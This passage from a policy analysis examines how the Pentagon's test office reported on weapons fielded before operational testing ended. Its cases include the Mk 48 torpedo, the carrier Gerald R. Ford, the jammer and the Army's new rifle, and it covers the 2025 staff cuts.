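3. DOT&E attributes the lack of data to early fielding and early operational testing. Apart from the seven early fielding reports, five reports clearly fit that description: the four operational assessments and one operational demonstration.
4. If all five were among the nine, the remaining four were early fielding reports.

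On this reading, at most three of the seven early fielding reports included a verdict on whether the system was effective. If "early operational testing" also covers three narrower reports, two of them on cybersecurity, the maximum rises to six. A report without a verdict on effectiveness may still have included one on suitability or survivability, and DOT&E says it comments on a system's progress when it can't give a full assessment.

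Under the stricter reading, at least eight of the 11 verdicts on effectiveness would come from other kinds of report, mostly on finished tests. The 36 percent effectiveness rate would largely leave out weapons fielded early, because the office often could not judge them. It would therefore be a poor estimate of the chance that a weapon fielded early works, and the totals do not show whether that chance is higher or lower.

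### The early fielding that nobody counts

Neither DOT&E nor the services publish how many systems went into use before their operational tests were complete, so nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate how often early fielding leads to a report. The seven reports in 2025 could cover nearly all the systems fielded early that year or only a tenth of them. For the same reason, the rise since 2022 could reflect more early fielding, better reporting or a habit of reporting each software release separately.

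The faster acquisition routes make the missing number more important. In fiscal 2024, 97 programmes had approval to use the middle tier route, and DOT&E received test strategies for 45 of them. It certified 37 as appropriate and rejected eight, mostly because they lacked the resources for realistic testing. The strategies for the other 52 programmes, more than half the total, were still in development or unavailable to the office. Many of these programmes would not have fielded anything yet, and some would not have been major programmes under the reporting law.

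Even for systems with a report, the lists give the date of the report but not of the decision to field the system, so a reader can't tell how long Congress waited. DOT&E could make the timing easy to check by adding the date of the fielding decision and the date Congress received the report.

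## What individual reports found, and what happened next

Many early fielding reports are classified, so the public has to rely on short entries about those systems in DOT&E's annual reports. These entries usually describe the tests and the main problems but leave out most of the numbers. The six systems below span the period from the first year of the notice requirement to fiscal 2025, and the reports on four of them are classified.

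### The first three reports

The first year of the requirement produced three early fielding reports. The first, on the Land Warrior computer and radio set for infantry, dates from April 2007. The other two, on the Mk 48 torpedo and the Stryker Mobile Gun System, an armoured vehicle with a cannon, followed in June.

At the time, DOT&E printed the summary letters from its reports to Congress in its annual report, unless a letter was classified. It printed seven of the eight letters on weapons awaiting a full-rate decision, but only one of the three on early fielding, the Land Warrior letter. The other two reports, including the one on the Mobile Gun System, are listed only by title and month, without describing the tests or their results.

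By September 2025, neither Land Warrior nor the Mobile Gun System was on the oversight list. According to DOT&E, the Army had also decided to put no new money into any Stryker vehicles after fiscal 2026. The torpedo is still in service.

### The Mk 48 torpedo

The Mk 48 is the heavy torpedo that American submarines fire at ships and other submarines. It uses its own sensors to find the target and steer towards it. The Navy fielded the first version in 1972 and has kept improving it since, with new hardware in numbered models and new software between models. DOT&E's 2007 early fielding report covered the Mod 7 model's new sonar receiver, and the two later ones covered software.

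In May 2019 the Navy fielded a version of its torpedo software called APB 5 before testing had ended, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Says Navy Fielded New Torpedo Mods Before Testing Ended*. It was supposed to make the torpedo better at detecting submarines and surface ships and at picking out the real target. DOT&E eventually reported on its completed operational test.

In fiscal 2023 the Navy next developed the Shallow Water Urgent Build, an addition to APB 5, to meet a classified fleet need. DOT&E issued a classified early fielding report on it in February 2024, and the Navy fielded the software the following month. The statute does not require the report to be ready before fielding.

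In the report, DOT&E could not assess a whole attack from start to finish because the tests up to then had not been realistic enough. In May 2025 the Navy fired 30 torpedoes during two fleet exercises, partly to collect more data on the shallow-water software. Twelve carried the next version, APB 6.

DOT&E never evaluated those firings. In July 2025 it stopped overseeing the Mk 48's operational testing, reasoning that the torpedo was not a major programme under the Navy's current acquisition strategy. It still oversees live fire testing of the torpedo's lethality. The Navy intends to keep the shallow-water feature in future versions, so the feature will probably stay in use for years without an independent assessment of a complete attack.

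### The carrier Gerald R. Ford

The *Gerald R. Ford* is the first of a new class of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. It has electromagnetic catapults, new arresting gear to stop landing aircraft, redesigned weapons elevators and a radar that no other ship carries. The Navy wanted the design to launch and service aircraft faster than the older Nimitz class and to need a crew about 15 percent smaller.

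The Navy took delivery of the ship in 2017 and sent it on its first deployment in May 2023, earlier than the test plan had scheduled. According to DOT&E, initial operational testing did not start until September 2022 and should finish in fiscal 2027.

Before the ship left, the Navy had checked the ship's basic functions, certified its flight deck and, in the summer of 2021, run three shock trials of increasing severity. In July 2022 the crew had practised defending the ship against drones and fast, manoeuvring small boats. The Navy had not yet held the planned live firings from the ship against targets that imitate anti-ship missiles, or measured how many flights the ship could sustain under the conditions it was designed for.

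DOT&E finished a classified early fielding report in April 2023, a month before the deployment. It covers the tests against drones and boats and the suitability of the radar. Few details are public, but the ship's entry in DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports that during the main exercise before deployment, the radar's availability fell when the ship needed continuous coverage, and an intermittent fault appeared. Spare parts are a particular worry because there is only one radar of this kind. An earlier classified report, from April 2022, had already identified deficiencies in the combat system, which the ship uses to defend itself.

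The deployment lasted 262 days. The Navy counted 8,725 catapult launches and as many arrested landings, an average of about 33 of each a day. The weapons elevators made 11,369 runs and moved about 1.8 million pounds of ordnance to the flight deck. DOT&E reported that the ship and its aircraft had managed enough flights to carry out the missions commanders assigned.

That is evidence that the ship can do useful work, but it did not answer the questions in the test plan. Calculating how often the arresting gear fails requires both the number of landings and a properly scored record of the failures. DOT&E reported in 2026 that the Navy had scored no reliability data on the arresting gear for operational testing since the test began in 2022, so DOT&E could not update its earlier reliability figures. It also said that the poor reliability of the catapults and arresting gear was still hurting flight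 operations, and that the crew still depended on technical help from off the ship.

The flying rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The ship came close to its required number of flights during some activities, such as qualifying pilots for carrier landings. But the aircraft were not configured for the combat mission on which the requirement is based, and the tempo was different. The elevators have also never had to deliver weapons at the rate that mission would demand.

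Later testing has gone slowly. Unplanned maintenance stopped the missile firings scheduled for early 2025, and the Navy had not rescheduled them by the time of DOT&E's 2026 report. A four-day demonstration of sustained flying, due in June 2025, also did not take place because of a crowded schedule and maintenance on the catapults and arresting gear. The Navy needs the results to validate the computer model that will estimate the ship's flying rate, and expects the final model runs to take six to twelve months after that. The Navy thinks it has enough data on the ship's vulnerability to cyberattack, while DOT&E thinks the ship still needs a cyberattack test at sea.

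One test did take place in January 2025, when the crew responded to four simulated weapon hits. DOT&E concluded that the ship's design supports robust damage control, despite shortcomings in some supporting systems. The trial also revealed previously undetected dependencies between vital systems. The ship had already completed a 262-day deployment by then.

At the end of fiscal 2025, more than two years after the early fielding report, DOT&E still had too little data to judge whether the ship was effective or suitable. The Navy had deployed it again that year. Fixes for the combat system problems identified in April 2022 were "largely unfunded", as they had been a year earlier. The Navy plans to replace the radar and has set aside money for an additional arresting engine, which it had left out to save costs and now hopes to install in fiscal 2029. Three more ships of the class are under construction.

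### The jammer: an early report and a later one

The Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band is the only one of the six systems whose early fielding report the public can compare with a report on initial operational testing issued less than a year later. Both reports are classified, so the comparison relies on entries in the annual reports, which give conclusions but no failure rates.

The jammer consists of two pods under the wings of the EA-18G, the Navy's electronic warfare aircraft, and is meant to replace the older ALQ-99. In 2021 the Navy approved low-rate production before any operational testing. It had not run the early operational tests it had planned, and relied instead on ground tests and early developmental flights. Defense Daily (2022) quoted DOT&E's view that the jammer met some key requirements but was "still underperforming in several important areas". DOT&E also warned that the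 Navy had no validated computer models to fill the gaps flight tests would leave.

A squadron deployed with the pods in July 2024, the month initial operational testing began. The deployed pods ran software version 5.2, while the test used the newer 5.3 series. The early fielding report used data collected up to the start of July, and the operational test finished in December 2024.

| Point | Early fielding report, November 2024 | Report on initial operational testing, July 2025 |
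|---|---|---|
| Software | Versions before 5.3 | The 5.3 series |
| Source of the data | Tests up to early July 2024, which DOT&E watched but which did not follow a plan it had approved | A full operational test under an approved plan, with computer models to supplement it |
| Effective? | Too little data for a verdict | At least as effective as the ALQ-99 against the threats tested |
| Suitable? | Too little data for a verdict, but poor reliability hindered missions | Not suitable, because reliability and availability still fell short |
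| Maintenance and training | No verdict yet | Met the maintainability requirement; users found the training adequate |
| Workload of aircrew and maintainers | No verdict yet | Too little data for firm conclusions |
| Survivable against cyberattack? | No verdict yet | Verdict classified |

The warning about reliability proved correct. In the entry it published after the early fielding report, DOT&E described reliability as a clear problem throughout the jammer's development. Most early failures had come from hardware, but the remaining ones seemed to come mainly from software. The full operational test then found the jammer unsuitable for much the same reason.

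DOT&E had seen the reliability data "markedly improving" and thought a strong recovery was possible. By July 2025 the jammer had made progress, but not yet enough for a favourable verdict, and DOT&E still described it as "continuing to develop into its potential".

The early report did not judge whether the pods were effective. The later report's findings were good news for the crews who already had the pods, but with two limits. The report compared them with the jammer that the Navy wants to replace, which is an easier standard than a modern enemy's air defenses. The open-air ranges also could not reproduce the most advanced enemy systems or a sufficiently crowded electronic environment, so DOT&E supplemented the flights with the programme's models. DOT&E considered the test adequate for the threats used, given the ranges available.

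The change of software also complicates the comparison, because the July 2025 verdict applies to version 5.3 and the first squadron had deployed with 5.2. If reliability was improving between versions, that squadron's pods may have been less reliable than the ones DOT&E later found unsuitable.

The Navy held its full-rate production review in September 2025, two months after the second report. DOT&E wrote that five squadrons had deployed with the jammer and that the Navy was planning an extended version to cover more frequencies. It advised the Navy to follow the recommendations in the classified report and to look for ways to test the jammer against harder threats.

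### The Army's new rifle

The Army's XM7 rifle and XM250 automatic rifle fire a new 6.8-millimetre cartridge and are replacing the M4 carbine and the M249 in close combat units. Both weapons carry the XM157, a computerised sight with a laser rangefinder that calculates where to aim. The Army has since dropped the X from all three names. The weapons and the sight are separate middle tier programmes on the rapid fielding route.

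The Army approved an urgent release of the weapons and the sight in March 2024 and began fielding them that month. It released the ammunition in April. Soldiers had tried the system in an operational demonstration in October 2023. The Army had also tested the weapons in Arctic cold and the general-purpose ammunition against some targets. DOT&E issued its classified report on the demonstration in May 2024, two months after fielding began.

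The best-known finding about the rifle comes from that report on the demonstration, not from the early fielding report of June 2025. According to DOT&E, the rifle with the sight mounted had a "low probability" of completing one 72-hour wartime mission without a critical failure. The public entry doesn't give a figure for that probability. Soldiers also rated the usability of the sight as below average or failing. The ammunition was more lethal than the M4's current round against the targets tested.

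DOT&E advised the Army to redesign the suppressor, the device on the muzzle, because it got hot enough to burn people and produced a visible heat signature. It also recommended reducing the noxious gas from the weapons and making both weapons and the sight more reliable. According to DOT&E, the Army's programme office made several technical improvements after the demonstration, to be checked in the next operational test.

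That test took place at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, in October 2024. The Army also tried the weapons in parachute jumps and tested the special-purpose ammunition for lethality. This time DOT&E judged the operational and lethality testing adequate to assess a unit equipped with the system. It issued the early fielding report in June 2025, with a classified annex on the ammunition.

Soldiers consistently qualified with their weapons and could engage targets at long range. The special-purpose ammunition was generally more lethal than the M4's round, and the weapons were safe for parachute jumps. But many of the earlier complaints recurred. DOT&E wrote that reliability, safety, ease of use and performance in the cold all needed improvement. Soldiers reported physical ill effects from the gas and worried about how hot the suppressors got. They still found the sight awkward to use, and most of the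 automatic rifles fitted with it failed to hold their zero, meaning the sight and the barrel no longer pointed to the same place.

The published findings don't include a new estimate for the 72-hour mission. The Army's changes may have made the rifle more reliable, but the public can't tell by how much, or whether the original finding still applies.

DOT&E stopped overseeing operational testing of the weapons and the sight in July 2025, a month after the report. It said that this testing, and the reports needed for fielding and full-rate decisions, were complete. It continued to oversee live fire testing of the weapons and ammunition because the Army had not finished testing the general-purpose round. DOT&E planned to report on that round by the middle of 2026, around the time the programmes were due to move to the normal acquisition route.

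POGO objected strongly and compared the XM7 with the M16, the only other American rifle since the Second World War to have brought in a new standard cartridge. It also wanted a test of whole squads. A soldier with the new rifle carries 140 rounds, compared with 210 for the M4, so a more powerful bullet doesn't automatically make the squad more effective. The rifle was one of many systems affected. POGO counted 251 programmes under oversight for operational testing in May and 152 in August.

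The two sides disagree partly about when testing is finished. POGO cited the 72-hour finding as a reason for more testing, although DOT&E had since assessed the weapons again and considered that test adequate. The early fielding report looked at the performance of squads as well as individual soldiers on firing ranges, but its public summary does not describe the kind of comparison between squads that POGO asked for. POGO's argument about the repairs is stronger. DOT&E told the Army in June to fix the weapons' remaining problems, then gave up oversight of their operational testing in July. Unless DOT&E restores that oversight, the Army will judge for itself whether the fixes work when soldiers use the weapons.

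### Other systems without a verdict

Like the *Ford*, several other Navy weapons with early fielding reports have stayed in use for years while their operational testing remained unfinished.

The long-range anti-ship missile, LRASM, is the closest to a final assessment. The Navy fielded version 1.1 in November 2023, seven months after DOT&E's early fielding report, and started the initial operational test in July 2024. That month the Navy fired a missile with a live warhead at a target at sea, but instrument problems prevented the test from producing the data needed to judge lethality. In March 2025 aircraft fired seven missiles together at a moving target, in a more realistic and demanding scenario than before. DOT&E expected to report on the completed test in fiscal 2026.

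The Triton surveillance drone is much further behind. The Navy intended to start its initial operational test in January 2023, but DOT&E refused to approve the plan because faults in the drone's signal-interception equipment made realistic testing impossible. The Navy declared the drone ready for initial operations that July anyway. By the end of fiscal 2025, it had fielded five more configurations without operationally testing whether any of them was effective or suitable. One of DOT&E's three early fielding reports on the drone addressed only whether the testing was adequate. DOT&E still described the drone's effectiveness at intercepting signals, its primary mission, as unknown.

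Some mine-hunting equipment on the Littoral Combat Ship may never be fully tested. In fiscal 2016 the Navy fielded two helicopter-borne systems, one to detect mines with a laser and the other to neutralise them, without initial operational testing. In its early fielding report of June 2016, DOT&E found that their reliability was low. Nine years later the Navy had supplied data from their use in the fleet, but DOT&E said the data were not enough to judge their effectiveness or suitability. The programme office told DOT&E that it did not intend to carry out the remaining evaluation. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that the ship and its mine-hunting package, together with other existing equipment, could replace the older minehunting ships and helicopters in the Middle East.

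The Over-the-Horizon ship missile got further through its tests. The Navy flew the last missile of the initial operational test in Norway in September 2024. DOT&E stopped overseeing the missile's operational testing in July 2025, the same month it stopped overseeing that of the rifle and the torpedo. It had still not listed a report on the completed test.

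## Whether the reports changed decisions

There is no clear public case of an early fielding report preventing or shortening a deployment. The best evidence of influence is that Congress restricted spending on the Mobile Gun System in the first defense act enacted after the Director's report on it. The services have also repaired some weapons after early fielding reports, and the Navy removed one system, but they generally had other reasons to act.

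### What a report could change

An early fielding report could lead officials to delay the fielding, limit it to certain units or missions, or withdraw the weapon. It could also lead to repairs, new tactics or more training for troops, or change how much money Congress votes for the programme.

The fielding decision is the hardest for a report to influence, because paragraph (5) requires the report only after the decision. The Army had been issuing its new rifle for 15 months when the early fielding report came out. A late report can still lead to a withdrawal or keep a weapon off the next ship. Some reports, such as the one on the carrier *Ford*, come between the decision and the deployment, which gives officials a little time to change their plans.

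Before a report arrives, officials who expect it might fix an embarrassing fault, wait, or arrange a trial so that the Director has something to assess. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition under President Biden, called DOT&E "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). He meant that the services test thoroughly because otherwise DOT&E will point out the gaps to Congress.

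This kind of influence is very hard to trace. When Special Operations Command chose not to field a version of its AC-130J gunship early, for example, the Director had no early fielding to report. If fear of a report ever leads a service to wait, there will simply be fewer early fielding reports.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that a report changed a decision would be a decision document or a law that cites it. A written response from a service accepting a recommendation would be nearly as good. The fact that a change came after a report counts as evidence only when there is no better explanation, because programme offices also learn about faults from their own tests and from users. For instance, when the Director reported on the Mobile Gun System in 2007, the Army had already planned seven corrective actions.

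By this standard, only one of the six cases comes close.

| System | What followed the early fielding report | Evidence that the report caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Land Warrior | No known change | None |
| Mobile Gun System | Congress restricted procurement money | Timing fits, but Congress was already interested |
| Mk 48 torpedo | More firings to collect data on the shallow-water software | Weak: the firings had other purposes too |
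| *Gerald R. Ford* | Plans to replace the radar | Weak: the concern was years old |
| Jammer | Better reliability | Weak: it was already improving |
| Army rifle | No known change | None: the known repairs followed an earlier DOT&E report |

Land Warrior is a poor test of whether the reports changed decisions. DOT&E reported that the equipment made units more effective, especially at night, so the Army had less to correct.

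### The Mobile Gun System

The 2007 report on this vehicle is classified, but *Stryker MGS*, DOT&E's public entry for that year, gives the report's main conclusions. DOT&E considered the vehicle too immature for combat and said the version the Army was deploying was not yet effective. New kinds of failure kept appearing. DOT&E advised the Army to check that the seven fixes worked before sending the vehicle into combat. By the time the entry came out, the Army was using the vehicle in the war zone, where the main gun proved accurate and crews used the gunner's sights to spot roadside bombs.

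Congress then put a section on the vehicle into the defense act for fiscal 2008. Bloomberg reported in January 2008 that the act would hold up a $484 million contract until the Secretary of the Army certified that the vehicle was reliable and effective, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Stryker MGS*. Bloomberg cited the Director's annual report, but the phrase it quoted, "not yet operationally effective", comes from that report's summary of the early fielding report, so the finding reached the press indirectly.

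However, Congress was interested in the vehicle before it had the Director's report. The House Armed Services Committee (2007) announced its approval of the bill on 9 May, and the early fielding report dates from June. The committee's report on the bill already included an item on the plan for deploying the vehicle. The Director's findings may have strengthened the case for the restriction, but they can't have first drawn the committee's attention to the vehicle.

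According to DOT&E's *Stryker*, the Secretary of Defense waived the restriction on 15 July 2008, about three months after the Army had hoped to award the contract. The Pentagon's own limit on production lasted longer. In 2008 the Secretary told Congress that full-rate production had to wait until the Army corrected a list of deficiencies, DOT&E reported, and the Army postponed its decision from fiscal 2009 to 2012. In December 2010 the Army dropped plans for full-rate production of this version, after building and fielding 142.

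The early fielding report probably had little to do with that outcome. DOT&E had identified 20 of the 23 deficiencies on the Secretary's list in its later report on the initial operational test. The Army also had an engineering reason to stop. It was moving the Stryker family to a new hull that protected better against explosions, and DOT&E noted that the gun vehicle could not take the new hull without a wider upgrade to deal with its weight and power problems.

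### The carriers' anti-torpedo system

The Director's criticism may have led the Navy to reverse its early fielding of an anti-torpedo system for aircraft carriers. The system used a towed sonar array, the Torpedo Warning System (TWS), to detect incoming torpedoes, and a small interceptor, the Countermeasure Anti-Torpedo (CAT), to destroy them. The Navy had worked on such a defense for more than ten years. It sped up the work after the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010 and an urgent request from its Fifth Fleet, according to DOT&E's *SSTD TWS & CAT* (2014).

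The Navy knew a report was coming because DOT&E, in its earlier entry *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System*, had noted the Navy's plan to field the prototype and promised an early fielding report in the first three months of 2014. The carrier *George H. W. Bush* sailed with the system that February, and the report followed in April. In March the Navy had found a fault in the arming device that would have made the interceptor much less effective. It designed a correction but could not install it on the deployed weapons because of safety concerns and the ship's schedule. DOT&E updated its report in August, after a briefing on the fault. The Navy had found the fault itself, so the correction is not evidence that the report influenced the Navy.

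DOT&E was harsher in its second report, in March 2015. Tests had not shown that the system could defend a carrier against realistic torpedo attacks, according to DOT&E's *SSTD TWS and CAT* (2015). Most tests had taken place in easy acoustic conditions, and for safety nearly all the target torpedoes ran deeper than real ones would. DOT&E also thought that the system's ability to raise the alarm came mostly from specially trained contractors who watched the displays. The *Theodore Roosevelt* deployed with the system that same month. Four more carrier deployments followed, by the *Harry S. Truman*, the *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, the *George H. W. Bush* again and the *Nimitz*. These deployments are the strongest evidence that an unfavourable early fielding report need not stop a service from fielding more of the same system.

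In the summer of 2016 the Navy cut the programme's future funding, planning to keep the installed systems running but stop development and testing after fiscal 2017. DOT&E's *SSTD TWS CAT* (2017) recommended restoring the money to finish that work. A trial that October had gone better, with operators detecting incoming torpedoes and the interceptor engaging one. DOT&E updated its early fielding report in April 2018, noting some progress but too little data to judge whether the system was effective or suitable. Five months later the Navy suspended development and decided to remove the equipment from its carriers by fiscal 2023, according to DOT&E's *Surface Ship Torpedo Defense (SSTD) System* (2018).

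James Geurts, the Navy's head of acquisition, told reporters that the Navy had weighed the system's effectiveness against its cost, Defense Daily reported. The programme had cost more than $700 million. Geurts did not credit the Director's reports in the remarks that Defense Daily quoted, though the reports may well have informed the Navy's view of the system's effectiveness. But the Navy decided to remove the system three and a half years after the harshest report, and DOT&E had asked for more money and testing rather than removal.

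Early fielding may have harmed this programme. DOT&E said it delayed the full system by three to four years, because the same few people had to build and maintain equipment for deploying carriers while still developing the system. The carriers also gained little from having the equipment early. DOT&E's *SSTD TWS and CAT* (2016) reported that the crews of the *Theodore Roosevelt* and the *Harry S. Truman* had rarely put the sonar array in the water.

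### What the services wrote back

The defense act for fiscal 2020 required the Director to ask the service secretaries for comments to include in the annual report, according to Wifcon's *Modification of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation Report*. The secretaries didn't mention early fielding reports in their letters on the annual reports for fiscal 2021 to 2024, although DOT&E wrote 20 early fielding reports in those years. This is only weak evidence that the services ignored them, because the letters were meant as comments on the annual report, and the secretaries could answer a classified early fielding report in private.

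The letters help date the repairs to the *Ford*. DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) had called the poor or unknown reliability of its catapults, arresting gear, radar and elevators the greatest risk to using the ship in combat. In a January 2022 letter, included in DOT&E's *Service Secretary Comments* (2022), the Navy replied to similar criticism that the arresting gear was now available 87 percent of the time, up from 76 percent, and the catapults 90 percent, up from 82. A year later, in the next set of *Service Secretary Comments*, the Navy gave an average of about 98 percent for the latest 5,500 launches and landings. Both letters came before the early fielding report of April 2023, so that report can't explain the improvement, though years of public criticism in the annual reports might.

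In January 2024 the Navy had its first chance to comment after that report and five others on its systems in the same fiscal year. It called the annual report factual and didn't discuss any particular system, according to DOT&E's *Service Secretary Comments* (2024). In its own letter, the Army supported DOT&E's recommendation to buy automated tools for collecting test data, but disputed DOT&E's view that the Army had too little data on an intelligence system. DOT&E had refused to approve the Army's plan for an operational test of that system, and the Army had run the event as a less formal "customer test" instead, according to DOT&E's *Distributed Common Ground System* (2023). That dispute didn't involve an early fielding report, but a letter this specific about one would be good evidence of whether the service had accepted it.

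### The office's wider influence

The evidence that DOT&E influences programmes before they field anything is much better. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reports that, of the 454 programmes DOT&E had overseen in the previous five fiscal years, service officials named 42 that had a serious dispute with the office. GAO studied ten of the most significant disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in every one. Most had ended in DOT&E's favour, or were likely to, with limited effects on cost and schedule.

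In two of GAO's cases, DOT&E's advice or its power over a later decision clearly mattered:

- DOT&E argued that the Army's new Paladin howitzer would give its crew too little protection from roadside bombs. The Army responded by planning to use the vehicle only on cleared routes. The under secretary for acquisition then directed the Army to develop and test an armour kit for the underside.
- The Navy wanted full-rate production of the P-8A patrol aircraft before it had settled how to test the next version. DOT&E said that it would not submit the report required for full-rate production until there was an approved test plan. The Navy agreed to a more demanding plan, and production went ahead on schedule.

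An early fielding report gives the Director no such leverage.

The *Ford* was another of the ten cases. DOT&E wanted the Navy to test the ship against underwater explosions before its first deployment, but the Navy proposed to wait until afterward. GAO estimated that DOT&E's option could delay the deployment by one to six months, and the dispute had not been resolved when GAO reported. The Navy held the trials in 2021, before the ship first deployed.

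DOT&E's concerns don't always change the Pentagon's decisions. According to POGO, as with the M1A2 tank, the Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter despite the many deficiencies described in the Director's classified report.

Michael Gilmore, the Director from 2009, made the broadest claim for early fielding reports. In his last annual report, he wrote that the problems identified in them were either fixed before deployment or made known to the commanders who depended on the equipment. He did not say how many were fixed, so his claim would be true even if commanders were told about every problem and none was fixed.

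Gilmore's best example of rapid testing was a family of armoured trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan. DOT&E insisted on tests with bombs as large as those in the field, which revealed serious weaknesses and large differences between models. Despite resistance from the Army, DOT&E reported the findings at once to Pentagon leaders and commanders. The programme then changed the design and modified trucks already in use. This is a strong case for testing during a war, but Gilmore did not say that DOT&E delivered the findings in early fielding reports.

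Two former acquisition officials whose programmes DOT&E had criticised also described the office as influential. LaPlante told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the press picks up the annual report and Congress pays attention to it. Frank Kendall, who held a similar post before becoming Secretary of the Air Force, said Congress saw the office as an "honest broker". He also called the office burdensome and thought scaling it back might make some sense. LaPlante was describing the effect of the annual report, which is public, whereas many early fielding reports are classified.

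### The complaint about late and costly testing

Service officials told GAO that some of the tests DOT&E wanted went beyond what was necessary and took too little account of limited resources. If such tests only confirm what programme staff already know, they make the weapon more expensive and delay it for little benefit. The House Armed Services Committee took up the issue of delay and singled out DOT&E for closer oversight, according to Defense Daily's *Gilmore*. Gilmore replied that operational tests could not give up rigour to save time and money.

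DOT&E's own figures partly support the complaint. *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* reports that problems emerged in the operational tests of 22 programmes in 2013. Ten had already seen the same problems in developmental testing, and Gilmore replied that these programmes had chosen to start the operational test without fixing them. Developmental testing had missed the problems in the other 12. One such problem was a software flaw that made it nearly impossible for a submarine sonar to detect ships in water with strong echoes. Early tests had taken place in calmer conditions, and the Navy discovered the flaw only hours before the operational test.

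Gilmore agreed that most of these discoveries came too late, but he blamed poor developmental testing. He also had some evidence that programmes acted on the results. Of 17 programmes with significant problems in their initial operational tests in 2011 and 2012, ten had made fixes and had verified them in a new test or planned to, and two had been cancelled.

GAO cited DOT&E's estimate that operational testing added about 1 percent to the cost of an average programme. The share can be much larger in the year of the test. The services' strongest examples were expensive. For example, GAO put the extra cost of an unmanned test ship for the Navy's newest destroyers at $320 million to $470 million, though the Navy might recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment.

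The complaint applies less to early fielding reports, which don't delay a weapon and can use existing data. A programme office may learn little from one, but the congressional committees and the commanders using the weapon may not know what the office knows.

### Where the public record runs out

Deploying a carrier or withdrawing a vehicle from a war is hard to hide. If early fielding reports often stopped or reversed deployments, some cases would probably be public by now. No clear case has come out, which is fairly good evidence that the reports rarely have this effect. It is only weak evidence about how often a service decided not to field a weapon because it expected a bad report.

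Repairs are much harder to follow. The Mobile Gun System is an exception because Congress required the Army to keep reporting on its deficiencies. DOT&E noted that the Army had sent its seventh update by December 2011. It counted 17 of the 23 deficiencies as fixed or worked around in 2011, and 22 two years later. For the anti-torpedo system, DOT&E wrote in its public entries each year from 2015 to 2017 that recommendations from the March 2015 report were outstanding. There were 14 at first, but they are classified, so outsiders can't tell what DOT&E wanted the Navy to do or how much of it the Navy did.

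## Who writes the reports, which systems they cover and who can read them

DOT&E can report on a weapon fielded early only if its staff follow the programme closely enough to know about the fielding and can get the test data. Since May 2025 the Pentagon has removed most of the office's civilian posts, and DOT&E has dropped about a third of the programmes on its oversight list. In July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to its annual reports from its public website. Those reports contain most of what the public knows about classified early fielding reports.

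### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times, he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of deploying the best weapons quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The law requires early fielding reports, so the order did not end them, and Hegseth told the office's new acting head to keep meeting the legal requirements.

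Descriptions of the cut range from just over half to about three quarters because they count staff differently. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Going from 126 posts to 30 is a cut of 76 percent. The lower figure came from a defense official who said the office had 94 people, including 12 military staff. Going from 94 people to the new total of 46 is a cut of 51 percent.

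GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation published that June, gives the authorised civilian posts by area. Its table assigns 89 of the 126 posts in May 2025 to an area and doesn't break down the other 37.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
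| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, ten of them in space and cyber. Land warfare got back only one of the 15 posts it had lost. Naval warfare had about half its earlier posts, although most of the recent early fielding reports concern Navy systems.

The office is about the same size as it was in 2006, and on paper each person has fewer programmes to follow, so the number of posts doesn't prove that it is now too small. But McQueary already had doubts about staffing in 2006, and the 2025 cuts also removed specialists and outside analysts within weeks.

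### What the smaller office can do

The "action officers" who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", meaning faults that no independent tester had recorded. Breaking Defense reports that expertise is now missing in fields including electronic warfare, which covers the Navy's new jammer.

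These officers had lost colleagues and had an interest in getting them back, and GAO's published findings include no weapon that reached troops with such a fault. But GAO itself concluded that the staff had more work than they could handle and that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of oversight. The risk is also hard to document, because if DOT&E misses a fault, people outside the programme may not notice it until troops use the weapon.

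The U.S. Code requires each service to report the results of all its operational tests promptly to the Director. In practice, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre, managed the raw test data under contract. Hegseth's order ended all contractor support within seven days and barred the office from requesting it again for 60 days. DOT&E's staff then had no proper access to the data for about two months, probably June and July 2025.

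DOT&E gave up operational oversight of the new rifle and the Mk 48 torpedo that July. There is no public evidence that the missing data influenced those decisions, but it was a bad time to judge whether a programme needed more testing.

The reorganisation also reduced the office's secure workspace, which staff need for classified work such as many of the early fielding reports.

### Independence and rank

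The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the President to choose a Director solely on fitness for the job, without regard to political affiliation. In May 2025 the office had only an acting head, Raymond O'Toole. In the same memo that cut the staff, Hegseth replaced him, effective immediately, with Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation. The statute's safeguards against removing a Director seem to give an acting head little protection.

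At her confirmation hearing, Amy Henninger, the President's nominee for Director, dismissed senators' concerns about the cuts, according to Liang (2025) in *The INSIDER daily digest*. She has since become Director.

Hegseth's order also eliminated the Deputy Directors, who belonged to the Senior Executive Service, the government's top civilian rank. GAO found that these deputies had kept the office running through changes of Director and had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, quote these findings in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The law doesn't require anyone to tell the Director when a weapon is fielded early, so the office may have to ask, and an action officer may find it harder than a senior executive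 to get an answer from an admiral.

### The case for the cuts

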